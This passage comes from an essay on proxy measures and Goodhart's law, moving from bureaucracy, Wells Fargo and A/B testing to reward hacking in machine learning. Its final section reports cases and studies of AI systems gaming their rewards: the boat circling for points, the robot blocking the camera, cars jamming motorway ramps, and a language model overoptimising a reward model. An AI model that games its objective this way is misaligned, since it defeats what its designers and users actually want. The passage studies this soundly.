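The American sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change in a 1940 essay on how bureaucracies shape the people who work in them. In what he called the *displacement of goals*, officials start by following rules as a means to something else and come to value following them for its own sake. In a passage from a later edition, reproduced by Rogers State University, Merton writes that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." Officials then insist on the correct procedure whatever the situation and find it hard to adjust when circumstances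 change.

Suppose the invoicing company once told its support staff to answer every message within four hours, because a plumber who can't send an invoice is losing money. Five years later, most of the staff are new and have learned the rule without the reason. A plumber writes that his reminders are going to the wrong client. Within ten minutes, an employee sends him a link to a help page and closes the message. The reminders still go to the wrong client, but she has followed the rule and believes she did her job.

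Jeff Bezos warned shareholders about this in Amazon's annual letter for 2016, under the heading "Resist Proxies". His first example was process. In large companies, he wrote, people can stop looking at outcomes and check only that they are following the process correctly. A junior leader may then defend a bad outcome by saying that the team followed the process. A more experienced leader would take the bad outcome as a reason to investigate and improve the process.

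Bezos's second example was an imagined customer survey in which 55 per cent of beta testers, who try a product before its general release, were satisfied with a feature, up from 47 per cent in the first survey. He called such a result hard to interpret and possibly misleading. One reason is that testers drop out. If 47 of 100 testers are satisfied at first and 15 of the dissatisfied ones then give up on the product, the satisfaction rate rises to 55 per cent (47 of 85) although nobody likes the feature any better.

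Bezos wanted the people responsible for a product to understand its customers first, partly by studying individual anecdotes, and then to use surveys and other research to find their own blind spots. But a designer's intuition is also a proxy for what customers want, and it can be just as wrong as a survey, as Bezos's enthusiasm for the Fire Phone's 3-D display had shown in 2014.

### Experiments on surrogation

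Merton described a habit that officials acquire at work. Accounting researchers have looked for a quicker process that they can produce in an experiment. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) named surrogation and drew on a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. A manager who should ask whether customers are delighted may ask instead whether the survey score went up. Michael Harris and Tayler explain in a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article that this is likely when the strategy is abstract, the measure is concrete and conspicuous, and the employee accepts the substitution, at least subconsciously.

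In two experiments, Choi and colleagues compared people paid on a single measure of a strategic goal with people paid on several measures of it. As they had predicted, those paid on a single measure were more prone to surrogation, which means treating the measure as if it were the goal. Having several measures may remind people that none is the whole goal. It can also mean that concentrating on any one measure pays less, which would change the behaviour even of someone who had never confused the measure with the goal.

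Money and belief are also hard to separate in a later experiment. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online participants to imagine that they ran a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of saving money on chemicals, all of which kept the water within the acceptable range but could lower its quality. Half the participants received a fixed $5, and the other half received a bonus of 20 per cent of the savings, converted from an experimental currency. On a scale from one to nine, where higher numbers counted as more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. The difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

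A participant could know that cheap water is not the same as safe water and still choose the larger saving because it paid more. Akinyele accepts that surrogation can be conscious, and gives the example of lecturers who raise grades late in the semester to get better student evaluations. Those lecturers know what they are doing, so they are gaming the evaluations. Akinyele's example of auditors fits surrogation better, because they may equate completing the audit programme, which sets only minimum requirements, with doing a good audit.

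Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and wanted the largest savings, and the other half that it was flexible and considered warnings. The averages were 6.03 and 5.58. The difference is not statistically significant, but an experiment with 40 people in each group could easily miss a modest effect.

Experiments without bonuses give better evidence about what people believe, because pay cannot explain the results. *Surrogation*, a seminar paper on measurement and mental effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even though they had no bonus to gain by raising it. Some of them may still have taken the measure as a hint about what the experimenter wanted, or as a reasonable guide when they had little else to go on.

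In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) scanned people's brains as they read phrases about measures and about strategies. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active for the measures. The paper also found support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. People who showed more brain activity and took longer to respond surrogated less. Slowing down may help people remember the goal, or careful people may both take longer and surrogate less.

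Giving people a part in choosing the strategy also seems to help. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that choosing a strategy reduced surrogation but, to their surprise, did not find the same effect from deliberating about it. If this holds in companies, the invoicing company's executives could ask all the staff how to get customers paid sooner, make the decision themselves, and leave the staff as attached to weekly openings as before. Choi and colleagues conclude that involvement in the choice itself appears both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. This is too strong as a general claim, because their own earlier experiments had found less surrogation when people were paid on several measures.

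In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), an experiment on product innovation, Kelly Wang, Linda Chang and Mandy Cheng tested whether companies can reduce surrogation by making their measurement systems more flexible. Flexibility helped when the business environment was more changeable and when investing in one project meant giving up another. Like the other experiments, this one shows how people decide in a controlled setting. Staff who talk to customers every week might remember the goal better than the participants did, or years of looking at the same dashboard might make them forget it more thoroughly.

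### Wells Fargo

Harris and Tayler's main example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which tracked its employees' cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) every day. They report that employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. In their view, the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships, and cross-selling was only ever a measure. The bank's earnings report for the third quarter of 2016 mentions an effort to "best align our cross-sell metric" with that strategy. The measure made some sense, because a customer who trusts a bank may well take out a credit card there. But opening an account that the customer never requested raises the count while damaging that trust.

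The most widely accepted explanation is the bank's bonuses. Other explanations include demanding sales quotas, relentless pressure to meet them, and a permissive sales culture. An internal investigation found that managers considered it acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one. Harris and Tayler argue that all of these were tied to the measurement system, because the bank could not have rewarded sales without rigorously counting them.

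This shows that the bonuses depended on the count, but not that anyone mistook the count for the goal. The bonuses of employees who knowingly game a measure depend on it too. Harris and Tayler write that employees "rationally responded" to the tracking, which sounds more like following their interests than forgetting what the bank was for. An employee who opens an account without asking the customer can hardly believe the customer wanted it. Pay and fear of missing a quota explain that employee's behaviour better than surrogation does.

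Surrogation is more plausible among the managers who received the figures. A manager who saw the number of accounts rise could have sincerely thought that customer relationships were improving. The willingness to accept ten poor accounts for one good one might reflect this confusion, but managers might also have known the accounts were poor and not cared. Evidence of what they believed at the time, such as whether they asked how many of the new accounts customers were using, would help to decide between these explanations.

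The bank's later changes cannot settle the question. It stopped paying employees to cross-sell, abolished all sales goals and began judging its success by at least a dozen measures related to customers. If employees open fewer false accounts afterwards, the cause could be the end of the bonuses, the end of the quotas or the loss of the single number everyone had been watching.

### Coming to want the number

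Showing people that the measure has diverged from the goal can correct surrogation, but this may not be enough if they have started to want the measure for its own sake. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it *value capture* when simplified metrics replace people's complex values. According to Neth's summary in *Against Proxy Optimization*, Nguyen objects that the metric distorts the values people care about.

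A person who wants to be healthier may start counting steps and, after a while, judge each day by the total. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* points out that a step count leaves out nutrition, posture and mental health. If they learned that the walking was ruining their knees, a person who had only mistaken steps for health would be dismayed, but one who had come to care about the total itself might keep walking anyway.

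Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but finds it unclear exactly what, because proxies also help people make decisions. Whether maximising a proxy does harm depends on other conditions, including how far the things it leaves out can decline.

Simple measures also help people work together. At the invoicing company, "help customers get paid sooner" could mean quicker support to one team, clearer invoices to another and firmer reminders to a third. If all three watch the average number of days to payment, they can compare their ideas and may notice when one team's change undoes another's. A new employee can use the number on her first day, before she has spoken to any customers.

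Some critics of metrics accept that organisations need them. The historian Jerry Muller says the problem is "not metrics, but metric fixation." MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* quotes him as part of an "intellectual backlash" against data-driven work. Harris and Tayler also call metrics crucial because they coordinate what people do, but warn that this coordination can amplify the distortions of a flawed metric. If every team at the invoicing company watches weekly openings, support staff will refer customers to the assistant, designers will move its button to the top of the screen, and salespeople will demonstrate it first. If each team instead followed its own idea of what customers need, one might keep working on the reminders.

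## How selection and layers of management widen the gap

Suppose the invoicing company stops paying bonuses for features and nobody flatters the chief executive. The product managers remember that the goal is to get customers paid sooner, and they score every proposed feature as honestly as they can. The features they choose will still tend to disappoint them, because picking the highest-scoring ones favours ideas they have accidentally overrated.

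### One hundred honest scores

The managers have 100 ideas (all the figures in this example are invented). The ideas' true values, after costs, follow a bell curve with an average of $0 a year and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of $10,000 a year. Each idea's score is its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same bell curve, so the managers are as likely to underrate an idea as to overrate it.

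The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the scores is 2, because true values and errors each contribute 1. The standard deviation of the scores is therefore about 1.41, and the top score averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. True values account for half the variance, so an idea's true value is on average half its score. The top idea is worth about 1.8, or $18,000 a year, rather than the $35,000 the managers expect.

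If the managers know less about customers, the errors might have a standard deviation of 3. The scores then have a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, and the top score averages 7.9. Only a tenth of that reflects real value, so the managers expect $79,000 and get about $8,000.

| Ideas scored | Top score (error 1) | True value (error 1) | Top score (error 3) | True value (error 3) |
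|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

A longer list widens the gap between score and value, even though the managers are just as honest and accurate as before. It also leads to a better choice. An idea picked at random would be worth $0 on average, so even very inaccurate scores are worth using. The harm comes when executives believe the scores. If they expect $79,000, they may promise it to investors, then blame the engineers when the idea brings in $8,000.

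*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this seems to be the easiest kind of proxy failure to beat, using Bayes' rule. Here that means dividing each score by two if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, or by ten if they have a standard deviation of 3. The managers would still choose the same idea, but they would no longer expect too much from it. They need to know how large their errors usually are, which they can learn only by comparing past scores with results.

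The choice itself gets worse when the people choosing know more about some ideas than others. Suppose 50 ideas come from support messages, like the requests for better reminders, and their scores have errors of 1. The other 50 rest on guesses about what people want, like the assistant, and their scores have errors of 3. The top score almost always belongs to a guess and averages 7.1, but the idea is worth only 0.7 on average. The best-scoring idea from the support messages averages 3.2 and is worth 1.6. Ranking ideas by their raw scores therefore favours those based on presumed demand, because nobody has checked that demand.

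El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of pursuing a measure very hard depends on how often the measure is extremely wrong. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the errors have long tails, meaning that huge errors are not very rare.

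Suppose the errors again have a standard deviation of 1, but each idea also has a 1 per cent chance of a typing mistake that adds 20 points to its score. A list of 10 ideas rarely contains such a mistake, and the top idea is worth about 1.0 on average. A list of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and when it does, an idea with a mistaken score comes top. The average value of the chosen idea falls to about 0.8, so the managers would have done better to consider fewer ideas.

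### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal. One is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a high measure also selects for error, and they consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. The 100 ideas are an example. A forum post on the scheme, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some merit, because Goodhart's money equation failed after banks changed their behaviour, whereas the managers' scores are as accurate after the choice as before. But the link between score and value weakens among the ideas they shortlist. With errors of 1, the correlation is 0.71 across a large pool and only 0.38 within its top tenth, so managers who argue over whether a 3.1 should beat a 2.9 are mostly arguing about errors.

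*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the measure reaches values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose the company's customers who send more reminders are paid sooner, but none sends more than three per invoice. The managers compare several designs for automatic reminders and choose the one that sends the most, 20 per invoice. The relationship may flatten out, so that the tenth reminder adds nothing. A different process may also take over, for example if clients' email programs start marking the reminders as spam after the fifth. *Embedded Agency* notes that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than regressional error.

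In *causal* Goodhart, the decision-maker's action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Well-organised customers might both open the assistant more often and chase late invoices sooner, so that openings predict prompt payment. If the executives then order a pop-up that opens the assistant at every login, openings rise but nobody becomes better organised. The link would break even if the executives understood this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that an AI model's answers can similarly get longer without getting better if length is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it.

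*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. If the product team adds the pop-up to earn a bonus, the executives have created what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story from colonial India much like the one about Hanoi's rats. Even without a bonus, a product manager who wants AI experience on his CV might notice which chat features the scoring method overrates and propose only those. The executives still pick the features with the highest scores, so they end up choosing ones that serve his career.

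The forum post calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful, and the categories can overlap. The pop-up, for example, is causal when the executives order it and adversarial when the team adds it to earn a bonus, but it affects a plumber the same way in both cases.

### How often product ideas work

Companies with large websites can estimate what an idea is worth by running a controlled experiment, or A/B test, which compares a random group of users who see a change with users who see the old version. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of six designs for a home-search box on a Microsoft property site. Before the test, 21 people guessed which design would win, and three were right, about as many as would be expected from random guessing. The winning design raised revenue from referrals by almost 10 per cent.

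In another case, Microsoft's advertising staff wanted to add three offers to the MSN home page and expected them to bring in tens of thousands of dollars a day. In a 12-day test on 5 per cent of the page's American users, clicks and page views each fell by 0.35 per cent. The lost clicks were worth more than the expected advertising revenue, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

Such results are common. Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments* quotes Microsoft's finding that only about a third of well-designed experiments meant to improve a key measure did so. Slides from ExP Platform (2016), Microsoft's experimentation group, report that another third made no significant difference and the last third made things significantly worse. Bing (2013) reported a lower success rate, where earlier tests had presumably already found many of the easy improvements.

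*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects success rates from several companies. The companies counted success in different ways, so the figures are rough. The last two columns give the share of apparent wins that would be false, meaning that the change had no real effect. That share depends on a test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real improvement of the size that matters.

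| Source | Ideas that succeed | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The third row shows how false wins arise. If a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them work, tests with 80 per cent power will detect 80. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, 2.5 per cent of the other 900 will look like improvements by chance, which adds about 22. Just over a fifth of the roughly 102 apparent wins are therefore false.

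People who believed in these ideas had already chosen them from many others, so the low success rates suggest that confidence inside a company is a poor predictor of results. The rates do not show that most features are unwanted, because many of the tests concerned small changes to pages that companies had been improving for years, and the measures, such as clicks, were themselves proxies. A success rate for experiments is also not quite the same as a success rate for ideas, since a company may test several versions of one idea, and Kohavi and Chen warn that people often confuse the two. The invoicing company has never tested anything, so a larger share of its ideas might work.

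### Why measured gains are too large

Even a real improvement tends to look larger in a successful test than it is, because a result has to be large before anyone counts it as a win. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It is the same problem as with the 100 ideas, with test results in place of scores.

Suppose 10 per cent of the invoicing company's customers chase a late invoice in a given week, and a clearer list of unpaid invoices would raise this to 10.5 per cent (invented figures). The company shows the new list to 2,000 customers and the old one to the other 2,000. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about one percentage point, and only a difference above 1.9 points counts as significant. With a real gain of half a point, the measured difference passes 1.9 points about 8 per cent of the time, when chance adds to the gain. The gains the company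 would then report average 2.3 points, more than four times the real one. A reliable test would need about 57,600 customers in each group, by the standard formula in Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer's paper.

Their main example of an untrustworthy result comes from GuessTheTest, a website that publishes case studies of A/B tests. It reported that a new page design had raised conversions (visits that end in the action the site's owner wants) by 337 per cent. Three of 82 visitors had converted with the old design and 12 of 75 with the new one. The three researchers had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at large companies and had never seen a gain anywhere near this. They calculated that the test had about a 3 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent improvement. Even if a third of all ideas work, the result had a 63 per cent chance of being false.

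One reader of the paper objected that the test was large enough to detect a gain of 337 per cent, so its power to detect a 10 per cent gain was irrelevant. Kohavi replied that a company has to calculate power before the test, based on a plausible effect size, and that in his experience gains above 5 per cent are rare. GuessTheTest later added a note that the test was too small and suggested repeating it.

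Companies that sell testing software can mislead their customers too. Optimizely's documentation said that a significance threshold of 90 per cent means a 10 per cent error rate. But if one idea in ten works and tests detect 80 per cent of real gains, 36 per cent of the apparent wins at that threshold would be false.

Similar caution applies when companies that sell usage-tracking software claim that customers rarely use most features. These companies benefit from reporting a high share of unused features, and their clients may not be typical. Rare use is also weak evidence that people don't want a feature. A plumber may export his invoices for the tax office once a year and still refuse to buy software that can't do it.

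### Passing a judgement up the hierarchy

The chief executive rarely sees test results or support messages directly. Suppose support staff score ideas from customers' messages, and product managers, department heads and the chief executive each base their scores on those of the level below. Suppose also that the support staff's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the ideas' true value to customers, and that each level's scores have the same correlation with those of the level below. If each level adds its own independent error, the correlations multiply, so the correlation with true value falls from 0.8 for support staff to 0.64 for product managers, 0.51 for department heads and 0.41 for the chief executive.

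A correlation of 0.8 would satisfy most managers, so nobody in the chain has reason to think anything is wrong. But if the support staff chose the best of 100 ideas by their own scores, their pick would be worth about 2.0 on average, in the units used earlier, while the chief executive's would be worth about 1.0.

Multiplying the correlations depends on the errors being independent. Manheim warns against assuming that correlations carry over from one pair of measures to the next. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, and so do well-coordinated people, but tall people tend to be less coordinated. With two links of 0.8, the overall correlation could be anywhere between 0.28 and 1, and with four it could be negative. The four-link correlation would fall below 0.41 if managers at every level favoured ideas that look good in a demonstration, and would be higher if the chief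 executive also talked to plumbers.

John and colleagues are more hopeful about hierarchies. In their example, a corporation that wants profit judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its salespeople by how many calls they make. Each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below. Salespeople can make more calls by keeping them short, even when longer calls would be more likely to end in a sale. This hurts revenue, so the department's managers have a reason to stop them. If the managers inflate revenue with an accounting trick, this hurts profit, so top management has a reason to step in. A company that allows too much of this may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this restraint from above a *proxy cascade*.

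This restraint does not eliminate honest mistakes, and it works only as well as the measure used at the top. If investors value the invoicing company more highly for having an assistant, pressure from above will keep the pop-up in place. Restraint also takes time to work. John and colleagues acknowledge that markets may not yet have corrected a new way of gaming a measure, and they cite a bank whose customer-satisfaction incentives soon began to reward some of its least profitable branches.

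### Inflation and competition

Regulators often respond to a gamed measure by demanding more of it, which can start what John and colleagues call a *proxy treadmill*. In their biological example, mothers' bodies once responded to a hormone signal that indicated whether an embryo was viable. Primate and horse embryos then evolved to produce an imitation of it. Mothers and embryos seem to have kept adapting to each other, and embryos now produce the enormous amounts of the imitation that a pregnancy requires.

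Forecasts at the invoicing company could inflate in the same way. Suppose the executives fund only features that at least 500 customers are expected to use each week. Product managers whose honest forecast is 400 write 500, so the executives stop trusting the number and raise the minimum to 800. When forecasts of 800 become common, the executives also ask for quotations from customers, and the managers learn to collect enthusiastic ones. Each proposal takes longer to write, but the executives may know no more about demand than they did at the start.

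It is hard for one person to stop inflating figures while others continue. When Princeton tried to halt grade inflation, no other university followed. Students began ranking Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy. A product manager who writes 400 when everyone else has learned to write 800 will lose his funding, even if his feature is the best one.

Oliver Braganza, who developed the proxy failure framework with John, had earlier modelled what such losses do over time. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) simulates people who compete on a proxy but also care to some extent about the goal itself. A set share of them lose in each round. Some losers drop out, and newcomers who inherit the winners' practices, with small variations, replace them.

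As in Baker's model of bonuses, the match between the proxy and the goal depends on the angle between them. At 60 degrees, people who work only for the proxy achieve half as much for the goal as they would by working for it directly, and at 120 degrees their work harms the goal.

Selection can move practices towards the proxy without anyone deciding to game it. At the invoicing company, the executives might disband the product team with the worst usage figures each year and tell its replacement to learn from the team with the best. If that team advertises its features with pop-ups, the new team will copy them along with its good habits. After several years, most teams might use pop-ups because they had copied the team with the best figures.

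In Braganza's simulations, the drift usually levels off before people work only for the proxy. Where it stops depends on how much the proxy reveals about the goal and how strongly people want to do their job well. The intensity of competition affects how fast practices change, and people work hardest when competition is moderate.

These results come from a simulation, and Braganza accepts that any single study of a real system is hard to interpret because such systems are complex. He also assumes that people know how their work affects the goal. An engineer may know that fixing the spam problem would get plumbers paid sooner, and may accept lower usage figures to do it. A manager who has come to believe that openings are the goal won't resist the drift in this way.

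## Proxy objectives in machine learning

The invoicing company's engineers know roughly what plumbers need, and some of them will act on that knowledge even when doing so lowers their usage figures. Developers who train an AI system often have to express what they want as a single number, and training then favours whatever raises that number.

Suppose the company lets its assistant chase late invoices by itself. For each unpaid invoice, the assistant can wait, send a polite reminder or send a firm one. Its *policy* is the rule that links each situation to an action or to the probabilities of several actions, such as a 70 per cent chance of a polite reminder when an invoice is ten days late. The *reward* is a number that scores what the assistant does. In *reinforcement learning*, the assistant acts many times while a training program adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward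 more likely.

Suppose developers are training an AI assistant to write payment reminders that get clients to pay sooner. Payment can take weeks, so they give the assistant a point whenever a client replies, because clients who reply usually pay soon afterwards. But clients also reply when a reminder confuses them. If confusing reminders bring more replies than clear ones, training will make the reminders more confusing. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. It is also *reward hacking*, because the assistant gains reward at the expense of the intended result.

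In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the best-known case. An agent playing a boat-racing game for points went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions this case and an older one, in which an electronic circuit produced by simulated evolution picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. In another case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put itself between the object and the camera, which was enough to earn the reward. The paper also cites a more systematic test by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

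### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues ask when improving a policy according to the proxy could make it worse according to the true reward. They call the proxy and the true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. A tie under either reward does not count as a disagreement.

Their example is a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms. The table compares what each clean room is worth to the owner with the reward the robot gets for it.

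| Worth to the owner (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Robot's reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone earns more than the bedroom and kitchen together, but is worth less |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Cleaning more rooms is always worth more |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen alone, but are worth less |

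A designer can therefore leave something out of the reward or ignore small differences, as long as what is missing never outweighs what remains. But the proxy in the first row becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns no reward but is worth 1 to the owner, while one that tosses a coin and cleans the attic if it lands heads earns 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner.

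Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can choose any probabilities for its actions, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. One version of the proof uses mixtures that follow the best policy with some probability and the worst policy otherwise. Every other policy has the same value as one of these mixtures. Suppose a policy matches the mixture with a 60 per cent chance of following the best policy according to the proxy, but the one with an 80 per cent chance according to the true reward. A 70 per cent mixture then beats the policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. This is avoided only if the two percentages agree for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

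The same result holds even among policies that come close to the best score. If the system has to choose from a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem shows that reward hacking is possible under almost any proxy, but not that it is likely. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as seriously as the reverse, although they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident.

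### What happens to things left out

The damage a proxy does is easier to predict when the things it measures compete for resources with the things it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a system an objective that mentions only some of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links such problems to the economics of incentives, including Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on bonuses.

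Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes cannot total more than 100. The designers set the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path; its starting point and the minimum of zero for each attribute are invented.

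| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Even split | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site improves at first because the system uses spare attention and the designers do want more revenue and engagement. After the even split, each gain in the proxy causes a loss of diversity and well-being that outweighs it.

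Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts, so it would not yet have settled. They also prove that optimising the proxy eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and a further condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that no attribute can keep rising or falling for ever while resources suffice and the true value stays above a given level.

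The philosopher Neth argues that this condition misses what makes proxies harmful. It is too weak because the attribute may be unable to fall that far. Suppose people care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* to at most 20. The true value is *x* + *y*, which peaks at about 6.64 when the two are equal. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with no beauty and a value of about 4.25. This is a fall from 6 if it started with 3 of each, but a rise from 4 if it started with 2 of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases.

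The condition is also too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level. Proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best achievable states all keep some omitted attribute above its minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any achievable state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they started. For example, a university department that counts publications may do better research at first, but later publish many variations of the same paper. Actual Balance holds if no increase in the number of papers could make up for losing all their significance. It would also hold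 at the invoicing company if no assistant could make up for having no payment reminders.

These conditions are easier to check than the original one because they require a judgement about the present rather than infinitely bad outcomes. But the results still concern where optimisation ends. A proxy can do good for years before then, and the model does not predict when the decline begins.

An objective can also fail by rewarding a useful intermediate step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that must pass through an intermediate goal to reach a final one. In an invented example, reaching the final goal earns 100 points, but getting back there takes 50 steps, an average of 2 points a step. If the designer adds a reward of 5 points for each step spent at the intermediate goal, the system scores highest by staying there for ever, because it can collect the smaller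 reward at every step.

### A correlation that breaks

Skalse and colleagues' definition counts almost every proxy as hackable, so it doesn't separate sensible proxies from foolish ones. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) sought a definition that does. If a system is rewarded for the opposite of the designer's goal, nobody would call its bad results reward hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable proxy. They also wanted a threshold for how bad a result must be, since a mediocre one is not necessarily a hack.

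Proxy rewards and reward hacking can both be defined relative to a *base policy*, the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

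In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars helped to regulate simulated traffic. The true reward was for short commutes, and the proxy was average speed, which is associated with shorter commutes among human drivers. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, which raised the average speed, while vehicles on the ramps stood still. The penalty for commuting time was about 25 times as large as under the base policy.

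In another simulation, the task was to control insulin for people with diabetes, and the proxy put lower insulin costs ahead of health. In a toy garden, the proxy rewarded a robot for watering tomatoes, but also for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. In all five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone reduced the true reward to well below the base policy's level. Three of the settings were already known examples of reward hacking, so the results support the definition but don't show how common reward hacking is.

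Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that depends on how far the new behaviour departs from the old. They measure the departure with the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when a policy reaches situations that were rare under the base policy. If the correlation is *r*, the gain in true reward is at least

(proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × divergence)) / *r*

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If the divergence is 1, true reward rises by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the formula permits a fall of up to 0.25, although true reward might still rise. The same improvement in the proxy is therefore better evidence of real improvement when the system has changed its behaviour less.

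### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how true reward changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. The proxy is a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers.

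The simplest way to optimise a proxy is *best-of-n* selection. The language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As *n* grows, the kept answers look less like the model's usual ones. The *KL divergence* measures this difference between two sets of probabilities, and for best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward in the experiments closely followed

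*d*(*A* − *Bd*)

where *A* sets the early gain and *B* the later loss. The curve peaks at *d* = *A*/2*B* and returns to zero at *d* = *A*/*B*. With invented values of *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.1, it peaks at 5 and reaches zero at 10, while the proxy keeps rising throughout.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
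| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

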